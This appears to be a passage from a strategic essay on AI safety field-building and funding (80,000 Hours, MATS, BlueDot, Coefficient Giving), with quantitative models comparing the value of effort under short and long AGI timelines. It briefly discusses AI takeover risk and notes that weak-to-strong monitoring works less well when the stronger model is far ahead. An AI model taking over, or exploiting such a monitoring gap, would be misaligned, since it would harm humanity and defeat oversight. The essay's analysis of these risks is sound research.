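80,000 Hours, which gives free advice on careers that do a lot of good, made the most public change. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the transition to AGI go well, because it thought AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) gives two further reasons. Laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place, so there was still a chance to shape them, and 80,000 Hours thought it could help more people act in time.

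80,000 Hours stopped most new work on other subjects, planned to expand headhunting, and advised other organisations to consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons" whatever cause they worked on. That advice would favour the programmes at the top of the table, but 80,000 Hours did not move all its work to them. It went ahead with publishing its career guide as a book, because the text was nearly finished and it expected the book to reach more people. It also put a lot into video. According to a review by 80,000 Hours (2025), people spent more than twice as many hours with its content in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024, mainly because of the videos. One reader of the review calculated that each hour of engagement had cost about $15 in 2022 and $18 in 2024. Neither the hours nor the cost per hour measures how many viewers change jobs, or how soon.

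The organisation has since lengthened its forecast. Some time after January 2026, it replaced "AGI by 2030" in its announcement with "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than by 2030. It kept the strategy. The change of wording came before the autumn's results, but it shows that the turn towards AGI never depended on one date. A five-year delay matters less to the choice of cause than to the choice between headhunting and student outreach.

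BlueDot has moved towards people with more experience. Its startup studio targets entrepreneurs who have already built companies, "rather than junior talent". BlueDot tells founders which problems need solving, introduces them to experts and helps them find money. It has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who are changing careers or starting projects. It has kept expanding its courses too, which trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. For BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, staff interviewed more than 50 experts on topics including how soon AI would pose major risks. The experts' strategies ranged from central government control of AI to wide distribution of it, so BlueDot had no single theory to teach.

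In 2026 MATS increased its programmes to three a year, which it says was to expand capacity for research and talent development (MATS, 2026). The autumn programme lasts 10 weeks instead of the summer's 12, and has a new track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. It gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, about twice the summer rate. As AI does more of the routine research, a fellow's output may depend more on the computing budget and on judgement about how to use it.

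MATS has evidence that this is already changing who gets hired. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people. Organisations had become extremely selective about juniors because nobody had time to supervise them, and AI was making the problem worse by raising the standard that new researchers had to meet. If so, past placement rates overstate the chances of people who start training now. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, said in its annual report for 2025 that it planned to adapt its training for careers other than research and policy.

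### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, pays for a large part of this work. Its capacity-building programme funds training, mentoring, events, student and local groups, and media such as podcasts. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says the programme is not mainly for direct work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records ARENA as one recipient. The programme's director also leads a wider fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, which has made more than 250 grants totalling over $400 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*.

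Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) describes a "diversified approach" that supports work likely to be good in many futures. For several years its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had expected AI progress to slow down. He had been wrong each time, and he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted events better. He also warned that Coefficient's spending on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to create new organisations at first takes far more staff time per dollar than giving more to existing ones, and because Coefficient preferred growth in 2027 and 2028 if it had to choose.

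Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Coefficient increased its funding partly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and partly because more donors were likely to appear and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. It concluded that money received now is worth more than money received in two years.

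These totals mix direct work with movement-building, so they don't show how the balance between the two changed. The largest named grants went mostly to research. Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, and Redwood Research was recommended for more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The institute is movement-building, but it recruits people who already have rare skills. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

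Coefficient Giving hedges between timelines through its team structure. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others, organised by subject, spread their effort across different timelines. In May 2026 it was hiring for the short-timelines team and the capacity-building team in the same round, and said that people, not funding, were its biggest bottleneck (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It evidently thought there was still time to build capacity, even though it considered transformative AI within a few years "quite plausible".

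### More money than people to spend it

If commitments reach $1 billion, Coefficient's spending in this area will have grown sixfold in two years. The field's workforce was growing by perhaps a quarter a year. Some of the money buys computing power and higher salaries, which do not require more people, but the gap between funding growth and workforce growth makes each capable recruit more valuable to a funder than in 2024.

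Grantmakers' work pays off quickly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from Coefficient's staff in May 2026, estimates that a new recruit would direct more than $30 million in their first year. The hiring notice from the same month gives a lower average of $10 million or more a year per grantmaker. The post adds that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend or invest tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years. As its timelines shortened, Coefficient had shifted towards identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them, and closed an open call for research proposals to free up staff.

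One reader, who has made grants for another fund, could not see why money should sit unused when at least five well-known organisations could each absorb another $10 million. Coefficient's staff replied with general reasons why good organisations can still be short of money, without discussing particular ones: some want a wider range of donors, some could spend more but the money would do at least as much good elsewhere, and some are waiting for staff to review them. The last reason supports the claim of a bottleneck, but the others suggest that Coefficient's standards also limit spending, so a recruit who can only approve good applications is worth less than the headline figure.

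Much of the expected money would come from the AI industry. Berger thought the AI boom would probably produce a surge of philanthropy, and BlueDot lists the OpenAI Foundation and early employees of AI companies among the likely donors to its projects. Coefficient says it is unclear how much money will arrive or when. People whose wealth is in AI company shares can give only what those shares sell for. Their wealth is likely to grow fastest if AI advances quickly, which would also leave the least time to spend it. Training grantmakers or founders now is partly a bet that this money will arrive in time to be used.

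Staff at the AI companies are the other new resource. Coefficient thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. Someone who leaves a company's safety team already knows the systems and the open problems, so they need no training. They could also mentor juniors, which would ease the shortage of supervisors that limits how many juniors organisations can hire.

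But a person who moves from a company to a non-profit does not enlarge the field. The gain is how much more they achieve at the non-profit than they would have at the company, minus the work lost during the months they spend raising money and hiring. It could be negative if the company loses someone who was delaying a dangerous release. Recruiting them is also expensive. Berger notes that safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, and that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire think the company jobs would do about as much good.

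### Results within two, five or ten years

For a deadline of two years, the evidence favours expanding programmes that already work. About a third of BlueDot's newcomers found full-time work in that time, and most MATS respondents published something within a year. A new programme takes time to set up. Coefficient made its first grant to the student project that became MATS in 2019, but the first cohort, of five fellows, did not start until the winter of 2021–22. Funders now decide much faster, and a founder can copy an existing curriculum. Even so, if a programme started today and took a year to open, its first students would have one year to become useful before the end of 2028.

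MATS showed results within five years. By 2024 it had about 157 alumni from its first four cohorts. At least a third of them, and probably many more, were in alignment work, and some had founded organisations. A funder should not expect the same from a typical new programme, though, because Berger, whose wife works at MATS, chose it as an example of an early grant that compounded. He also says that many of Coefficient's most important grantees did not look promising at the start, so a funder choosing in 2019 would have had to pay for other projects as well, including some that led nowhere. The choice depends on the return on the whole set of early grants, and MATS's success is weak evidence of that return.

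Over ten years, the record supports patient work more strongly. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists took the subject seriously and there were too few people to hire. It paid for training and early research centres, and the field now has more than a thousand workers. The growth came partly from progress in AI, which would have attracted researchers anyway. The next ten years may also be different, because today's students may not have the time that early recruits had to learn, publish and train others before AI can do much of their work.

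No programme has measured its effect on AI risk. Jobs and papers are the best substitutes, but they don't show whether the work was good or whether a laboratory used it. It would be easier to find out how many people a programme adds to the field. About 600 applicants reached the final stage of selection for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. If most of the unsuccessful finalists have AI safety jobs two years from now, MATS mainly helps people enter the field sooner. If few do, it adds researchers the field would otherwise lack.

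Funders could get the answer before 2028. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* lists retention after one, two and three years as a question its data could settle. The same method of looking up public profiles would work for applicants the fellowships rejected in 2023 and 2024. A programme that still has its application lists from those years could do this in a few weeks.

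## The case that effort counts for more if AI arrives soon

Levin's multipliers, which made effort before 2029 count for more than later effort, came from an internal survey, but the arguments for them are older. In November 2020 Kokotajlo, whose timelines were getting shorter, asked forum users for reasons to plan for early or late arrival, apart from how likely each is (*What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*). Kokotajlo's first suggestion was that AI safety may be more neglected if AI comes soon, so each person's effort would achieve more. Later writers added that people can foresee near events better, know the leading developers, and do concrete tasks better than remote ones, and that an early arrival is more dangerous.

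### A smaller field at the deadline

If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and for fewer years. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that the world was not taking a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously, so those who were had outsized influence.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan took up the question in 2023 because of doubts about outreach to students and school pupils. He showed that effort counts for more if AI arrives soon simply because there is less time for work to accumulate. Suppose only 500 people ever work on AI safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty. If they split their first decade evenly between the two scenarios, the early one gets 2,500 person-years of work and the late one gets 7,500, because everyone works on the late one in the second decade. To give both the same amount, all 500 would have to spend the whole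 first decade on the early scenario. If the field instead grows by 26% a year, the second decade contains ten times as much work as the first, so the late scenario would get far more even if nobody worked on it in the first decade.

Attention has grown quickly, however. In September 2026, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight is in place. Even if AI arrives in 2028, many more people will have tried to influence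 it than Kokotajlo had reason to expect in 2020.

This weakens the case for short timelines only if attention is about to level off, because the case depends on how much more work would be done by a later date. A field that keeps growing by 26% a year will have done ten times as much work by the end of 2038 as by the end of 2028. If it instead stays at its 2028 size, it will have done only about three times as much. The field could also shrink. One reply to Kokotajlo suggested that very long timelines may be as neglected as short ones, because they probably include a slump in AI during which people stop thinking about the subject and dismiss safety researchers as doomsayers.

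Speeches and open letters also leave much of the work undone. A new regulator needs a law, a budget and inspectors before it can stop anything, and if AI arrives soon, there will be little time to put any of these in place.

### Knowing what to prepare for

Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what distant problems will look like, favours work on near ones. People have a good idea which companies would build transformative AI if it arrived in 2028, how they would train it and who would hold office. In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, Greenblatt argued that people can aim their efforts better when the world has changed less.

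In the 2020 discussion, one participant guessed that if transformative AI came within seven years, there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would build it, a 20% chance that DeepMind would, and a 40% chance that someone else would. Six years later, both companies are still among the leaders, but so is Anthropic, which did not exist at the time. Someone who had spent those years getting to know OpenAI and DeepMind would have been well placed with some of today's leading companies, but not all of them.

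Another participant replied that people can work out what an action will do over a short period, but the action can't change very much in that time. Over a long period, a small action could have almost any effect, but nobody can calculate which, so the participant thought it sensible to gather general resources, above all knowledge. Kokotajlo answered that people would have plenty of power to change things on short timelines, because all the important events would happen within a few years. The other participant doubted this, because if building AI is profitable and the technical knowledge is public, stopping it is hard however clearly someone sees it coming.

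Both could be right about different kinds of work. A researcher who knows how the next models will be trained can design a test for them. But an official may be unable to slow either of two racing companies, even knowing about the race.

### Access to the leading developers

Many people who worry about AI risk work at the companies that build the most advanced systems, or collaborate with them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists these ties among the advantages of an early arrival, because developers are more likely to adopt new safety methods when they know the inventors. The ties would probably weaken if governments took over AI development or if its centre moved to China. Kokotajlo made the similar point in 2020 that ideas reach the people who build AI through chains of acquaintances, and reported having much shorter and stronger chains to important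 people in the United States than in China.

Several people with this access have concluded that it gives them too little influence. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. When another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a similar warning, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed it, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). By then, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In October, Bengio wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to former students and colleagues, urging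 those who put safety first to leave.

If safety staff cannot persuade a company to hold back when its rivals do not, their access is worth less than an outsider would assume. It may still be worth something, because a safety team can improve a model's training or monitoring without asking the company to give up its lead, and someone who leaves to work for an evaluator brings current knowledge of how the company works. The argument for short timelines also requires only that people have more influence if AI arrives soon than if it arrives later. Even weak influence over a company in 2028 could be more than the same person would have over a government project in 2040.

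Access does little for new recruits, though, because an undergraduate who joins a reading group today is unlikely to have any influence inside a leading company by 2028.

### More risk to reduce

Greenblatt also thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, and that most efforts achieve more where the danger is greater. Delaney calls a version of this argument "firefighting". Someone who thinks AI will probably not cause a catastrophe may believe most of the danger lies in unusually early arrivals. If, for example, half of it lies in the earliest 20% of scenarios, a person who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should concentrate on those.

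For half the total risk to fall in the earliest fifth of scenarios, those scenarios must be four times as dangerous on average as the rest. For example, a risk of 20% in the early scenarios and 5% in the others meets this condition and gives an overall risk of 8%. But anyone who puts the risk in the later scenarios above 25% cannot hold this view, because four times that risk would exceed 100%. The argument is therefore consistent only with an overall risk estimate of 40% or less.

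A larger risk isn't necessarily easier to reduce. In the 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo considered "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people before a catastrophe. He reasoned that if the chance of success is 1% without them and 10% with them, effort probably achieves more in the worlds that get a warning, although these are safer to begin with. Jeyapragasan likewise thought that probabilities near 50% are easier to move than those near 0 or 100%. If an early arrival raises the risk from 5% to 20%, safety work has more to prevent, but if it raises the risk from 60% to 98%, most of what people try will probably fail. Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of the case depends on one's views about the risk.

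### Concrete tasks

Greenblatt's last reason is that people tend to think practically and in detail about what is close, and vaguely or in idealised terms about what is far away. Someone who expects to hand over a monitoring tool next spring has a user, a deadline and a way to find out whether it works. Ord, who also defends planning for later dates, agreed in an interview that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

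The same preference could also draw too many people towards near tasks. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) weighed this against the fear of looking silly, which might put people off preparing for early AI. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will seem to have wasted them in 99 cases out of 100. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this fear was the stronger influence, and that too few people were preparing for an early arrival.

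That was a fair guess in 2015, but few people in AI safety would now be embarrassed to prepare for 2028. They may instead fear looking foolish for planning around long timelines. Ord says that people dread spending years on a project only for AI to make it obsolete, but points out that feeling like a "chump" afterwards does not mean the decision was wrong.

### Why an extra year of work is worth less in a larger field

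None of these arguments quantifies the extra value of effort if AI arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt's report estimated it for two of them, neglectedness and foresight, by assuming that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of total effort.

The assumption comes from ignorance about how hard the problem is, as an earlier post by Cotton-Barratt explains. Suppose that making AI safe will take somewhere between *a* and *b* researcher-years, and that nobody knows the right order of magnitude, so each one in the range is equally likely. The chance that *x* researcher-years are enough is

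*P(x) = ln(x ÷ a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)*

The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve:

*1 ÷ (x × ln(b ÷ a))*

The benefit of an extra researcher-year falls in proportion to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total number of researcher-years. If the work needed ranges from 100 to a million researcher-years, every doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points when the total is 1,000 and a tenth of that when it is 10,000.

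Cotton-Barratt found that returns are also roughly logarithmic for a field made up of many problems, as long as their difficulties span several orders of magnitude. The rule is least accurate near the beginning or end of a field. In one simulation, researchers worked in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 should have halved the value of an extra unit, but it fell only by a factor of 1.4.

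Some work in AI safety may not follow the rule. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard. Each extra payment removes about as much rubbish as the last, however much others have already paid. Inspecting data centres might be similar, if there are always more to inspect. In that case, neglectedness gives no reason to favour early scenarios.

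Making advanced AI safe may also require a minimum amount of work. If it takes at least five years of consecutive experiments, extra effort before 2028 is worth nothing, however few people are working on the problem. Cotton-Barratt discusses a task of this kind, which requires a known amount of routine work in addition to a part of unknown difficulty. The formula gives the most weight to cases where total effort is smallest, so it is most misleading when that total is too small to succeed.

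### The two models

Cotton-Barratt called the problem *S* if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years of 2015, and *L* if it arrived 20 to 70 years after 2015. The value of extra work on each, *v*, is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. With logarithmic returns, this gives

*v(S) ÷ v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)*

The *r* term is inverted because extra work is worth less where more work will be done. Researchers at the institute supplied the estimates.

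| Ratio | Meaning | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early arrival relative to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | How relevant today's work is to the early problem, relative to the late one | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | All the relevant work done before a late arrival, relative to an early one | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done on the late problem, relative to the early one | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

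Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but extra work preparing for it was still worth about three times as much.

This first model assumes that work today has no influence on how much others do later, which rules out movement-building from the start. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that work breeds more work. If total effort on a problem grows exponentially, someone who raises the total by 1% today also raises every later total by 1%. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. An extra unit of work is a larger percentage of a small total than of a large one, so its value depends only on the probability of the problem and the work already done:

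*v(S) ÷ v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)*

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and that the second probably overstated the value of work on the late problem because it placed no limit on growth before the deadline.

The estimates are too few and too varied to settle the question. Only five people estimated each of the last three ratios, without discussing them first. Multiplying the lowest figures in the first model gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153, although neither set of figures may have come from a single person. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

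Uncertainty about the future size of the field also lowers the result. Suppose a late arrival is equally likely to bring twice as much work as an early one or 18 times as much. The average is ten, but extra work is worth far more if the field stays small, so the right method is to average 1/2 and 1/18. This gives the same answer as knowing that the ratio is 3.6. Using 3.6 instead of ten in the first model reduces the result from 3.3 to 1.2. A real chance that interest in AI safety will fade is therefore enough to remove most of the advantage of early work, at least on the 2015 probabilities.

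### The same models with newer forecasts

Those probabilities are out of date. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think AI is at least as likely to arrive by then as in the following fifty years. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and a long tail, which probably makes the two periods about equally likely. Changing the ratio from 0.22 to 1 makes the first model's result 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the second's 1 × 3 = 3, so both models now favour "soon".

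The other estimates are just as old, however, and a period that ends in 2035 is too long for someone choosing between grants today. It is more useful to compare AI arriving in 2028 with AI arriving in 2038. The table below applies the first model to these dates. It keeps the 2015 figure of 1.5 for relevance and uses the field's growth to estimate how much more work would be done by the later date. By 2038, the total would be ten times the 2028 total if growth continues at 26% a year, or three times if growth stops after 2028.

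| Chance of arrival before 2029 | Field keeps growing | Field stops growing after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Erdil) | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 50% (just under Kokotajlo) | 15 | 4.5 |

Work aimed at the early date comes out ahead in all four cases, though only slightly for someone who shares Erdil's forecast and expects the field to stop growing. The ratio of ten is also close to the nine-to-one difference Levin assumed between work before 2029 and work after 2036. Neglectedness alone could therefore account for multipliers of that size, but only if the field keeps growing for another decade and its returns stay logarithmic.

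Delaney reached a milder conclusion without a model and suggested planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines. In Kokotajlo's spring forecast, that percentile fell around the start of 2029. Greenblatt went further and argued that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because such work also tends to be useful if AI comes later.

### Direct work or movement-building

The argument so far applies to effort that has its effect before AI arrives. If AI comes in 2028, the field's neglect that year doesn't make the work of a student who becomes productive in 2030 more valuable. Cotton-Barratt made the same distinction, matching late arrival with work such as encouraging people to consider careers in AI safety, and early arrival with direct work on problems such as how to give an AI the right values. Delaney also lists growing the community as a strategy for medium and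 long timelines.

High leverage on short timelines therefore makes slow outreach harder to justify. In the earlier comparison between two grants, outreach was the better choice only if, in the worlds where it had time to work, it did more than 1 + *L* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as much good as the researchers. The first model's ratios for relevance and neglectedness, 1.5 and 10, make *L* equal to 15, so the threshold is 4.75 for someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance and 16 for someone who gives it 50%. In the mentoring example, a year of mentoring yielded 12 researcher-years if AI took 15 years to arrive, compared with one from direct work, which exceeds the first threshold but not the second. If the field stops growing in 2028, *L* is only 4.5 and the thresholds fall to 2.1 and 5.5, so mentoring exceeds both.

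The updated result of Cotton-Barratt's second model favours "soon" even when all the value comes from growth, but the model assumes that extra work starts to attract more work immediately. Student outreach takes a long time to have that effect, so the result doesn't support using it to recruit on short timelines.

The argument does support faster kinds of movement-building. Suppose a recruiter starts in January 2027 and spends three months of working time persuading an experienced security engineer to join the field. If the engineer starts in July and AI arrives at the end of 2028, the recruiter has turned three months of work into 18. Those 18 months are as neglected and well aimed as any other work done before AI arrives, so this kind of recruiting has even more leverage than direct work, provided the engineer would not have joined anyway.

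People disagree about how quickly newcomers become useful. The 2023 post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* responded to people who were dropping their other plans for projects that might help if AI arrived soon, though many of them lacked the research experience to contribute much. It proposed that they write separate plans for AI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk, multiply by the probability of that date, and follow the plan with the highest score, which for many might mean doing a doctorate.

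One reader replied that people overestimate how long they need to train. A few newcomers had made useful contributions within a year, although most of them already had a background in machine learning, and several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. The reader also thought it more useful to be one researcher among 300 than one among 1,500. If returns are logarithmic and total effort is proportional to headcount, a researcher would be five times as useful in the smaller field. A newcomer who is a third as productive as an experienced colleague could then do more good in the smaller field than the colleague would in the larger one.

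Ord told Wiblin that the risk of finishing too late matters little for a slow project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. That reasoning leaves out the extra leverage of early work. If *L* is 15 and the chance of early arrival is 50%, a project that does ten times as much good in the later worlds is below the threshold of 16, while one that does a hundred times as much is well above it.

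## The case that effort counts for more if AI arrives later

People who favour planning for short timelines usually compare how much danger they could remove at each date. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that they should also compare how good the future would be without that danger. Even without an AI takeover, humanity could end up under a dictatorship or in a war between great powers, so preventing a takeover does more good in a world that would handle its other problems well.

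MacAskill and Taylor make this argument in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note that Forethought published in January 2026. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists Taylor as the note's co-author.

### Three dates for automated AI research

MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate only leverage, not how likely each date is.

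| Automated by the end of | Likely leader | The world at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely a current leading company in the United States | Much like early 2026, with little use of AI outside software and no binding international agreements |
| 2035 | Probably the United States, perhaps a newer company or a government project, with a substantial chance of China | About ten years' experience of AI at or above the 2026 level |
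| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI built into the whole economy, and a safety field with 20 more years of learning and saving |

They also expect AI to advance more slowly after automation if automation comes later. AI can improve through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production, and people will probably automate the fastest of these feedback loops first. An explosion of progress in 2027 would therefore come mostly from better software. If each improvement is hard to find, AI will also take longer to arrive and longer to advance afterwards.

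Kokotajlo guessed the opposite in 2020. He reasoned that if AI arrived later, a new system would have more computing hardware to use, and the breakthrough would be more likely to have come from a sudden insight. METR's finding that AI assistance was speeding up Anthropic's research fits the idea that software comes first, but it can't show how fast AI would advance after a breakthrough in 2045. Much of the case for later dates depends on that unsettled question of speed, because most of the benefits MacAskill and Taylor expect come from institutions having time to react.

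### Two kinds of impact

MacAskill and Taylor call a reduction in the risk of takeover "takeover impact" and an improvement in how the future goes if there is no takeover "trajectory impact". Work to prevent AI-assisted coups and keep public debate informed has trajectory impact.

Let *P* be the chance of avoiding a takeover and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale where a future after takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is *P × K*. If people raise *P* to *P′* and also improve *K*, they add

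*(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (improvement in K)*

The term before the plus sign is takeover impact, and the term after it is trajectory impact. Each depends on success with the other problem.

For example, suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover and that the future would then be worth 0.2. Alignment researchers who raise the chance to 85% add 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in expected value. If other people had already doubled the value of that future, the same research would add 0.02. Similarly, someone who raises the value from 0.2 to 0.25 adds 0.04 if the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, but only 0.02 if it is 40%.

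So the best AI arrival date to plan for isn't necessarily the one where people could reduce the risk of takeover most. They might reduce it more if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives later, but the future without a takeover might also be worse.

### What extra time adds

If AI arrives later, money, researchers and knowledge have more time to accumulate. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, compared with its size at the end of 2027, the movement would be two to six times as large by the end of 2035 and six to 55 times as large by the end of 2045. They accept that it could also shrink, lose its money or drift from its values.

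However, extra time gives people more leverage only if their resources grow faster than the movement's total. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of extra work depends on its size relative to that total. A donor whose savings grow by 25% a year while the movement's total effort grows by 26% loses a little leverage each year. Junior staff may gain leverage. Delaney points out that many people in AI safety are early in steeply rising careers, so they will have more influence if AI arrives later.

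Better understanding is harder to measure. Researchers have only recently examined some threats in depth, including AI-enabled coups and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence to AI systems bit by bit. If AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 rather than 2027, people will have eight or 18 more years to work on such problems, possibly with AI's help. MacAskill and Taylor expect progress in philosophy, mathematics and the design of institutions to help too. The benefit is greatest for work on the quality of the future, where people still have only a basic idea of what to do.

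A later arrival also makes it easier to spend a lot of money well, because funders have more time to start organisations, train researchers and expand what works. If AI then advances slowly, there may be a long period in which AI systems can do human-level research while people still control them. Funders could then pay to run as many equally skilled copies of these systems as their budgets allowed, without recruiting or training people.

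If AI arrives later, institutions would have more warning of each problem and more AI labour to help solve it. Forethought expects this to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. Pandemics and wars are the clearest cases, followed by extreme concentration of power, damage to public knowledge and the corruption of people's values. Governments and companies would also be more used to AI. Wider use could put biological weapons and misinformation within reach of more people, but MacAskill and Taylor weakly expect the benefits to outweigh this.

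Slower progress should also make a takeover less likely. Many safety methods use a weaker, trusted model to monitor or train a stronger one, and they work less well if the stronger model is far ahead. A lower risk of takeover makes trajectory work more valuable, because its benefits are more likely to survive, but it leaves less risk for takeover prevention to remove.

### What extra time takes away

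If AI arrives later, the risk of takeover will probably be less neglected, and today's movement will have weaker ties to the leading companies. Governments and other donors should understand the problem better by then, and might even deal with it without the movement's help. Ord adds that people who warn about catastrophic risks could lose credibility if many years pass without the dramatic effects they predicted.

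Today's AI may also be unusually safe. Pretraining on human writing gives models a detailed understanding of human values before later training shapes their behaviour. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would start without that understanding. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble current models, but AI that arrives later might not. MacAskill and Taylor regard this as the best reason to think an early arrival carries less risk of takeover, though they still expect the overall risk to be lower on longer timelines.

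Waiting also has dangers. AI that can help design a pandemic but can't protect people from one adds some risk every year it exists. Great powers may be especially likely to fight while each fears the other will reach superintelligence first. If superintelligence would end these dangers, a shorter wait means fewer years of exposure.

China's growing influence is the change that matters most in their estimate. Western companies now lead in AI, and the United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips. By 2035 or 2045 China may make its own. A late explosion in AI progress would also depend more on producing chips in bulk, and China may be able to expand its industry faster. Ord suggests that American export controls could help China do so by giving it a reason to build a chip industry and, by 2035, 13 years to get good at it.

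One reader of the note could not see why the United States should be expected to lose its lead. MacAskill and Taylor give reasons, but no evidence of how quickly the lead might shrink. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that accepts a shortage of computing power for the next ten years. Under this strategy, China hopes to keep its models only one or two years behind by using smuggled chips and American technology, and to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. This somewhat supports the idea that China could gain power without the best models, but it makes a Chinese lead in AI itself less likely by 2035 than by 2045.

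### Estimating the value of the future at each date

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how the value of a future without AI takeover depends on when AI arrives. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in "near-best" futures, and that humanity can reach one only by avoiding four kinds of failure over roughly the next century.

| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
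|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Printed result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

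Each probability assumes success in the rows above it, so multiplying down a column gives the result. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Values are good enough if people who start with them would reach the best values through careful reflection. The last kind of failure occurs if people fix their values too soon, suppress important ideas or cannot strike bargains between different moral views.

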